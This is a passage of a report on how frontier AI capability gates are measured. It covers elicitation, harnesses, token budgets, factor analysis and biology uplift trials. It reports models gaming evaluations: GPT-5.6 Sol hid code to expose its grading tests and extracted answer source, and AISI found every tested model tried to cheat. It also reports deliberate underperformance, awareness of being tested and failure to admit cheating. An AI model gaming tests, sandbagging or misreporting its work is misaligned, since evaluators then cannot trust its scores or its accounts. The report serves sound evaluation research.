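Overlapping intervals do not settle whether one model is better, because both models faced the same scenarios and a scenario that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. A paired comparison takes this into account. But even if GPT-5.3-Codex completed every scenario its predecessor did and four more, two equally capable models that differed on four scenarios would have a one-in-eight chance of producing a result this one-sided. Cyber Range alone would therefore have been weak evidence for treating one model as High and the other as below High, as OpenAI did. OpenAI also had two other tests, whose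 value as a check depends on whether their errors are independent.

### Choosing more informative questions

A developer can also reduce random error by choosing better questions. A hard question reveals little about a weak model, which will almost certainly fail it, and an easy question reveals little about a strong one. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) measure how informative a question is with a standard formula from educational testing:

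information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of answering correctly, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information is greatest when p is 50%, and a question the model answers correctly 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much. This is why the many short tasks in METR's suite did little to narrow the interval for Mythos Preview.

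Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from the results of 102 models, then gave each new model the questions that were most informative at its level. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fluctuated less than with randomly chosen questions, even though the method used fifty times fewer questions. They tested the method only on general benchmarks, using six open models at different stages of training. To apply it to a dangerous-capability test, a developer would first need results from many models to estimate the difficulty of the test's questions. The developer could then focus on questions that a model near the trigger would answer correctly about half the time, since the gate depends only on whether a model is above or below the trigger.

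### Small error bars on a capability index

An index built from many benchmarks can have small random errors. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economics paper on the price of AI services, combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each of 782 models. The standard errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. On this scale, a model expected to score 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, would be expected to score about 53% if its capability rose by the median standard error, and 97% if it rose by the largest.

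Models with more scores generally had smaller errors, as the variance formula would suggest. The median standard error was 0.187 among the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 among the strongest fifth, because companies and independent testers run more benchmarks on leading models. Zhu had expected the best models to be the hardest to measure because they come close to full marks on many benchmarks.

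These error bars do not cover every problem with the scores. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older and newer models, and could check nine of them for signs that models had seen the questions in training. Six showed such signs. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the spacing between models enough to reduce one estimate of the annual fall in AI prices from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments". A gate with a fixed trigger depends on levels, so a stable ranking and a small standard error are not enough to show that a model belongs below the trigger.

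### Measuring shared error

To show how much its extra tests help, a developer would need to publish the correlations between the tests' errors. Correlations between scores are easier to calculate, but they also reflect the models' capability. In Zhu's data, the median correlation between the rankings from two of the linking benchmarks is 0.81. This would be expected if capable models do well on most tests, and it does not show that the errors are related. The r in the formula is the correlation between what remains of the scores after subtracting capability. It is positive if a model that scores lower than it should on one test also tends to score lower than it should on another.

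Zhu looked for such patterns in what the capability estimates left unexplained, but had too few overlapping results to analyse because different benchmarks cover different models. The same problem arises with dangerous-capability tests when each developer runs its own tests on its own models. Nguyen and Fithian could model shared errors because METR had run the same suite on 26 models. However, their analysis covers related software tasks, and the correlations they found may not apply to a set of tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

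An independent institute could estimate r by giving the same dangerous-capability tests to many models under standard conditions, then repeating them with the strongest elicitation it could manage. The difference between a model's two scores on a test would estimate that test's error, and the institute could calculate how these errors correlate across models. Repeating the tests only under standard conditions would measure just the random variation between runs, which is probably unrelated from one test to another, so the tests could look independent even if a model held back on all of them.

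The institute would need a fair number of models to estimate the correlation. With twenty, an estimated correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. In the invented example with no shortfall, the average of four tests would then miss between 6% and 14% of dangerous models. Even 6% is more than twice the 2.3% a developer would expect if it assumed its tests were independent.

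## How far elicitation moves the scores

If an institute repeated its tests with stronger elicitation, some scores would rise a great deal and others would hardly move. Testers can strengthen elicitation with better prompts and tools, or with scaffolding in which copies of the model criticise each other's work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions research in which such techniques improved results as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Newer measurements do not fit a single multiplier, because the gain also depends on the test and the model.

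A score therefore means little without a description of how testers obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model leaves out the elicitation method, it is only a claim about a test set-up.

### Prompts, retries and workflows

Attackers can keep improving a system after its developer has finished testing it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone could improve one with eight hours on a single high-end AI chip and no outside help. They took an open coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and let it retry tasks, take more steps, rewrite its own prompt after a failure, train on its own successful solutions and revise its workflow. On 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high-school students, this small amount of computing could raise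 the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, for example from 50% to more than 70%.

The challenges were easy and the model is now old, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a frontier model would do. The comparison with company and government evaluations is more useful. Those that Wei and colleagues reviewed all allowed repeated attempts, but none let the model improve its own prompts, training or workflow.

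Retries help more against some targets than others. A model can make unlimited attempts to crack a stolen file, but a login page may lock after a few failures. A test that counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, like OpenAI's Capture the Flag test, is therefore a better guide to attacks on the stolen file than on the login page.

### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can affect the score more than the model's reasoning effort does. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning rather than of a dangerous capability, in which the model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. If this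 test were a capability gate with a trigger score of 80%, Astra would be below the trigger with the standard harness and above it with the other.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets long. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 62.7% at the highest setting. With the other harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so a developer could not assume that only a rich attacker would find the better set-up.

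OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores on this test, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

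ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because treating every model alike makes comparisons fair, and it now reports both results. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

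Fixed test conditions complicate the case for a headline measure. They let an auditor repeat a test, but they can also lower the score of a model built to work differently. A rule could instead require the best harness available for each model. The auditor would then have to rely on the developer to identify that harness, and a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to do so.

### Larger computing budgets

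McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how computing budgets affect scores in several fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they gave models many more tokens than published tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain across six models when the budget rose from the usual level to the largest one tried.

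| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

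Models varied widely around the two largest averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget.

On cyber tests, by contrast, all ten models that AISI ran on its 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On TLO, the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Anterola and colleagues chose 100 million tokens as the budget for their shared cyber threshold, so their rule would have understated what those three models could do.

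Elicitation can move scores enough to change whether a model passes a gate. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models. If the gate were set at eight hours, these models would pass at the smaller budget and fail at the larger one. The 14-hour figure is a rough extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, as AISI noted in an earlier post.

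AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and long attacks matter most for a cyber gate. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so keeping the same budget for years would understate each new generation's capabilities by a larger amount.

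Testers cannot simply keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Repeating many tasks many times at that budget is expensive for a tester, but a single attempt cost about $10 on average, which most attackers could afford.

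More attempts can also make a model look better than it would be in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model credit for its best submission. Scores fell on most tests when they counted only the first or last one. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, so the best of many attempts is a reasonable measure of hacking ability, but a novice following instructions for growing a virus may not know which of five answers is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but 9 when it was not.

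### Removing refusals and fine-tuning

OpenAI tested the effect of fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests and to use a web browser for biology research, and also trained it on hacking challenges.

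On one set of long-form questions about biological risk, the ordinary model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline.

Scores changed less on the other biology tests than on this one, which was the only one of the four OpenAI ran itself that the model had often refused to answer. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it on protocols with planted errors. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model was still below High in both biology and cyber.

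### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

Weak elicitation makes scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. A model cheats when it gets the answer by breaking the rules of the task or exploiting a fault in the test. The score is then no longer a lower bound on the skill the test was meant to measure.

METR (2026) encountered this when measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and the last column applies a hypothetical 24-hour gate.

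| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. The highest figure would put Sol far ahead of both.

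None of the three methods is satisfactory. Some attempts that METR counts as failures might have succeeded if the model had not taken a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A gate based on the time horizon alone would have excluded that evidence.

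For a cyber gate, some cheating is also evidence of danger. A model that breaks into the scoring software instead of solving the task has still shown some skill at breaking into software. A developer could record this separately from the score.

In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Such rates are minimums because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

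An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI staff read the records of test runs to catch cheating, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected their published results. But when CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched its past records, it found models that had successfully cheated, for instance by looking up walkthroughs of hacking challenges.

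Asking a model what it did is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Someone has to read the records, which takes time that outside testers often lack. Reading them can also reveal errors in the other direction. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records and found refusals and faulty use of tools, both of which can make a model look weaker than it is.

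### Underperformance and awareness of being tested

Evaluators have seen models underperform on purpose, as Apollo Research did with GPT-5.3-Codex. They have also seen models recognise that they are being tested. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. These observations do not show how much either behaviour lowered the scores, if at all.

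A developer has reason to worry about models that deliberately hold back on tests, because this could affect many tests at once. A fault in one test's software lowers only that test's score. But tests of dangerous capabilities share features such as simulated networks and questions on restricted subjects. A model that held back whenever it recognised a test of this kind would score too low on all of them, and averaging the scores would not correct the error.

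*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested whether training can bring out abilities that a model is hiding. The models were built to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and training on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill without it. AISI also had some success with training in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where a team of testers looked for deliberate underperformance in specially built models. AISI warns that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that holds back because of its own goals. AISI's exercise used only ten models and one team, too few to estimate how often such methods would work.

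### Whether other kinds of evidence avoid the problem

The evidence so far suggests that the cause of under-elicitation determines whether it lowers some test scores more than others. Refusals badly affected only one of OpenAI's four biology tests for gpt-oss. A small computing budget lowers mathematics scores more than medicine scores, but this difference is little help to a cyber gate, which relies on cyber tests. Both of AISI's cyber tests needed very large budgets, so a developer that ran several such tests with a small budget would probably get low scores on all of them.

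Supporters of several indicators can reply that a gate should combine different kinds of evidence, rather than several automated tests. An expert can rephrase a question that the model refuses and investigate a strangely weak answer. In an uplift trial, people can carry out steps for which the model has no tools. These methods avoid some faults of automated tests, but they also have limits. Participants may have too little time, as they may have had in Anthropic's virus trial for Opus 4.6, or be worse at using the model than a practised attacker. A model that refuses or deliberately holds back in automated tests may also do so with people.

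Outside evaluators can avoid more of these problems if the developer gives them enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
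| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internals and can fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

A developer can supply a version of the model that does not refuse, even if evaluators have only black-box access. Reading the model's reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it failed a task or declined to try. Fine-tuning lets them look for abilities that prompts do not bring out. They also need time to find and fix faults in their own tests, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators could also check surprising results and avoid some false alarms. Supporting this work takes up the developer's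 staff time and increases the risk that its secrets leak.

METR had fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its own harness. METR still could not produce a time horizon it trusted, and its conclusion relied partly on scores OpenAI had supplied. If OpenAI's own tests had failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, METR's conclusion would have shared that error. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

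The shortfall therefore differs between indicators. Using different methods can catch errors caused by a token limit, a poor harness or a badly worded question. There is much less evidence that it would catch a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test, unless one of the methods retrains the model.

### When elicitation can put a limit on risk

A developer that wants to rule out a danger needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as only a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how testers might set an upper bound on what particular attackers could get from a model with the methods available now, even though they cannot find the most the model could ever do.

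For human attackers, this means comparing labour and skill. If a hundred full-time contractors try to misuse a model and fail, the lone terrorists they stand in for would probably fail too, since the terrorists are fewer and probably less skilled. That conclusion holds only until someone publishes a better method, so the developer has to repeat the test. While the model stays on its own servers, the developer can retest it and add safeguards if the result gets worse. It cannot withdraw open weights, and no team of testers can stand in for everyone who might later improve the model. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss is therefore stronger evidence about a well-funded attacker in 2025 than about one with the methods of 2027.

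Ruling out deliberate underperformance is harder. Testers can fine-tune the model on tasks similar to those in the test, but the resulting score is an upper bound on the model's ability only if three conditions hold. The model must underperform during the training as well as the test, so that the training has something to correct. The people or software grading its answers must be able to recognise weak ones. The training must then change the model's behaviour.

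Any of these conditions can fail. If testers have only ten tasks and use five for training, the model might hold back on just one kind of task that happens to be in the other five. Human graders may not recognise an answer that is better than any they could write. Human demonstrations may teach a model to copy a method that suits it less well than its own. Redwood Research considers the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question. It assumed in its post that models at the time could not hold back selectively, but METR's observations of Sol make that assumption less safe.

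### An experiment on shared shortfall

To find out whether different indicators miss the same models, researchers could build a set of models whose abilities they already know. Some would have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill and hide it in various ways, while others would lack the skill. Separate teams would assess every model without knowing which ones had the skill. One would run automated tests, another would use expert red-teamers, a third would run an uplift trial, and a fourth would have white-box access and permission to fine-tune.

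The key result would be how often automated tests and red-teamers miss the same model. Suppose that 40 models hide the skill and that each method misses 30% of them, or 12 models. If the methods' errors are unrelated, both should miss about 9%, or roughly four models, and a developer would gain a lot by adding red-teamers to its automated tests. If both fail for the same reasons, they could miss the same 12, and the developer would do better to spend the money on stronger elicitation.

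The researchers should include ordinary causes of shortfall, such as small token budgets and poor harnesses, because they can add and remove these and measure the difference. To study deliberate underperformance, they would have to use models made to underperform, which may be easier to detect than real cases. If two teams missed the same models, that would be strong evidence against counting the teams as independent checks. Even if they caught different ones, both might still miss a model that deliberately underperforms without having been made to.

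## Whether the tests measure one capability or several

Even with perfect elicitation, a developer can misjudge a model if the tests measure the wrong skill. The choice between a composite index and separate indicators also depends on whether dangerous skills rise and fall together across models. If one underlying ability drives all the scores, a model that is unusually good at hacking will be good at almost everything else, and averaging the scores loses little information. If the skills vary separately, an index can hide a high score in one of them, as with the hypothetical model that was strong only in hacking.

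### What it means for a test to measure a skill

Psychologists can only infer traits such as openness to experience from people's answers and behaviour. They call such a trait a construct. A model's latent hacking capability is also a construct. A test has construct validity if its scores accurately reflect the construct its designers want to measure.

An Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same skill have convergent validity if their scores correlate, so a model that does well on one hacking test tends to do well on another. They have discriminant validity if their scores correlate more with each other than with scores on tests of different skills. If scores on one hacking test correlate as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with scores on a second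 hacking test, the first hacking test may only be measuring general ability.

The simplest way to describe scores that all depend on one ability is a one-factor model:

x = λf + e

Here x is a model's score on a test, and f is the model's general ability, which is the same for every test. The loading λ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e is the part of the score that general ability does not explain. If x and f both have a standard deviation of 1, general ability accounts for a share λ² of the variance in scores, so a loading of 0.87 means that it accounts for about 75%.

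The remainder e includes random error and any real skill that only this test draws on. A developer would like to average away the error, but the skill may be the dangerous one.

Suppose skills follow a bell curve, an index measures general ability perfectly, and a gate should stop any model whose hacking skill is at least one standard deviation above average. If general ability accounts for 75% of the variation in hacking skill, a model half a standard deviation above average on the index has a 13% chance of reaching the hacking threshold. If it accounts for 95%, the chance is about 1%. An index can therefore summarize most models well and still miss some dangerous ones.

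### How an index combines tests

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates ability and difficulty together. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ stands for the model's ability, b for the question's difficulty, and a for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of answering correctly.

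The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimate a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Few models have taken every benchmark, but those that took several link the benchmarks together, so the index can compare two models that have no test in common.

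The formula also shows why very different scores do not prove that two tests measure different skills. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% on Cyber Range and solved none of CyScenarioBench. A single hacking ability could produce both results if CyScenarioBench is much harder. Better evidence of separate skills would be one model clearly beating another on one test and clearly losing to it on the other.

Ho and colleagues found signs of this kind of specialisation. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on the coding test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, but chose one for simplicity.

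The index accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is a good reason to use an index to track general progress. It is weaker support for using one to decide whether a model's cyber or biology capabilities are too dangerous to deploy, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and neither the tasks nor the index isolates the skills an attacker needs.

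### Evidence from general benchmarks

Several studies have found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Working out what that factor represents is harder.

Kearns suspected that scores on different tests rise together mostly because of model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. He used scores from 4,395 open models on 19 sets of problems, ranging from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Model size was an important part of the explanation, but it accounted for only about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

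Kearns then built a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence scores. He also replaced the usual straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped one. The dominant factor split into three main ones, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. This split seems to have come more from the S-shaped curve than from separating out size, because the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns used the curve without including size. The apparent number of capabilities therefore depends partly on a statistical assumption.

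The new model also predicted scores somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns held out one set of problems at a time, fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the existing method, and about 70% of the difference came from a single set of problems.

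Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied newer models and set the main hypotheses before the analysis. The data covered 421 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, but only 96 had all twelve scores. Four benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure something the other eight do not.

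The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after adjusting for release date. A factor counted only if it was stronger than those found in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single index, the simple average of those eleven, accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear under the linear methods that fitted best. It appeared for most of the other benchmarks too, so a single index misses some structure across the whole set. The single index did better than the three factors under methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted less well.

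The two tests can disagree because the structural one sets a higher bar. With only 96 configurations, the second factor Zhu observed would have had to be about 1.7 times as strong to count. The data therefore did not establish a second factor, but they did not rule out a second skill either. Even the three-factor prediction was typically off by 0.43 standard deviations. A developer could use such a prediction to choose which models to examine more closely, but would still have to test the dangerous skill itself.

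Even when two abilities are very highly correlated, a gate that tests one instead of the other can reach a different verdict on models near its cutoff. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in other subjects across 1,000 open models. Yet about 22% of the top 50 models by science and mathematics score were not in the top 50 by total score. Random error in the scores could explain some of that difference.

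These studies may also make a gate based on an index look safer than it is, because they compare very weak models with very strong ones. A frontier developer usually has to judge models that are close together in general ability. Suppose general ability accounts for 75% of the variation in a skill across all models. Among frontier models that differ only 30% as much in general ability, it would account for about 21%, if the rest of the variation in the skill stayed the same. An index that separates old models from new ones may therefore be a poor guide to which of two new models is better at hacking.

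### Dangerous skills can move separately

The best factor studies use general benchmarks, and comparable work on dangerous-capability tests is scarce. The closest studies examine whether models behave safely rather than what they can do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in eight safety benchmarks run on 134 models. One factor reflected how strictly a model refuses requests and was almost unrelated to another that included a test of truthfulness.

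*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, shows how an index can suggest a common trait that the data do not support. The best single summary of the scores captured 48.7% of their variation, but a check against random data found no common factor. A summary score can always be calculated, even when the tests have nothing in common.

Dangerous skills probably depend heavily on general ability. A model needs to write and understand code to find security flaws, for example. But developers can deliberately weaken or strengthen a specific skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method that lowered models' scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while largely preserving their general abilities. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically to find and exploit flaws. An index that worked well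 for ordinary models could raise a false alarm about a model whose hazardous knowledge had been reduced, and miss the danger in one trained for a hazardous skill.

A test can also measure different things in different models. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a model can solve some genetic-sequence tasks by using simple clues, such as sequence length, without understanding the biology. Evaluators can check for this by removing the clues and seeing whether the score falls sharply.

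### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Indicators of biological capability differ most between written tests and laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than PhD-level experts on questions about fixing failed experiments (a little over 80%, compared with 44%). People without a scientific background were also much better at writing a workable plan for recovering a virus when they had a model's help.

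*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

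Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined results from all five of the study's tasks. They estimated that a model's help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, but the interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that a model lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

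*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, done on paper and computer. The novices used several of the same models as the laboratory participants, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

| Source | Task | Effect of a model's help | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a workable plan for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 |
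| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computer-based biology problems | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task (later estimate) | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The ratios measure different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, ten of whom did the written tasks. Still, their results make it unlikely that the models' age explains the whole gap, because models of the same generation helped novices a lot with written tasks. Newer models might help more in the laboratory, but the trial cannot show how much.

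Part of the gap probably comes from a real difference in what people need. Someone growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy, which is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also miss a wrong answer that an expert would catch.

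But the difference is only partly between written and practical work. When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. The UK AI Security Institute found a related weakness without using a laboratory. Models could find the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to put them together in the right order. A computer-based test of DNA design might therefore have predicted some of the laboratory problems that the troubleshooting questions missed.

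Weak elicitation may explain another part of the gap. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them, so people were not getting the models' best answers even on tasks without laboratory work. However, in the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. It has not published the detailed results, so it is hard to tell why the findings differ.

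The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, nearly three times the actual figure. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI models did not finish more often, but they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit.

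A gate based only on the troubleshooting questions, with expert performance as the threshold, would have required stronger safeguards for every frontier model the UK AI Security Institute was testing by late 2025. A gate that required safeguards only after a statistically significant result on the trial's main measure would have let the models through, but it would also have missed a real doubling of the odds about 64% of the time. A gate that used both tests would have required safeguards if crossing either threshold was enough, but not if both had to be crossed.

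### Running both kinds of test on the same models

To find out whether written scores predict danger in the laboratory, researchers would have to give both written tests and uplift trials to several models at different levels, and see whether the models with higher written scores also give people more help. Testing one model is not enough, because if it scores high on the written test but provides little help in the laboratory, the laboratory tasks may simply be harder, just as one cyber test can be harder than another.

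Each trial should include people with a model but no special training, people trained by experts to use it well, and people with only the internet. If the trained group did much better than the untrained one, elicitation would explain much of the gap between the model's high written scores and the laboratory results. If both did equally badly, the written test would probably be missing something that laboratory work requires. Researchers would also need written tests that models have not yet saturated.

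Such trials would be expensive. If 6.6% of people finish the tasks without a model, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate (with a one-sided 5% test). Testing three models would require seven groups, or about 1,750 people, with a trained and an untrained group for each model and one shared internet group. Researchers could reduce the number by measuring progress through each step instead of counting only those who finish.

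If models with higher written-test scores consistently gave more help in the laboratory, a developer could set its trigger at the written score that corresponds to a dangerous amount of help and run the cheaper written test most of the time. But if models ranked differently on the two measures, no written score would reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the developer would need a separate indicator for laboratory help.

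## How to decide when danger cannot be ruled out

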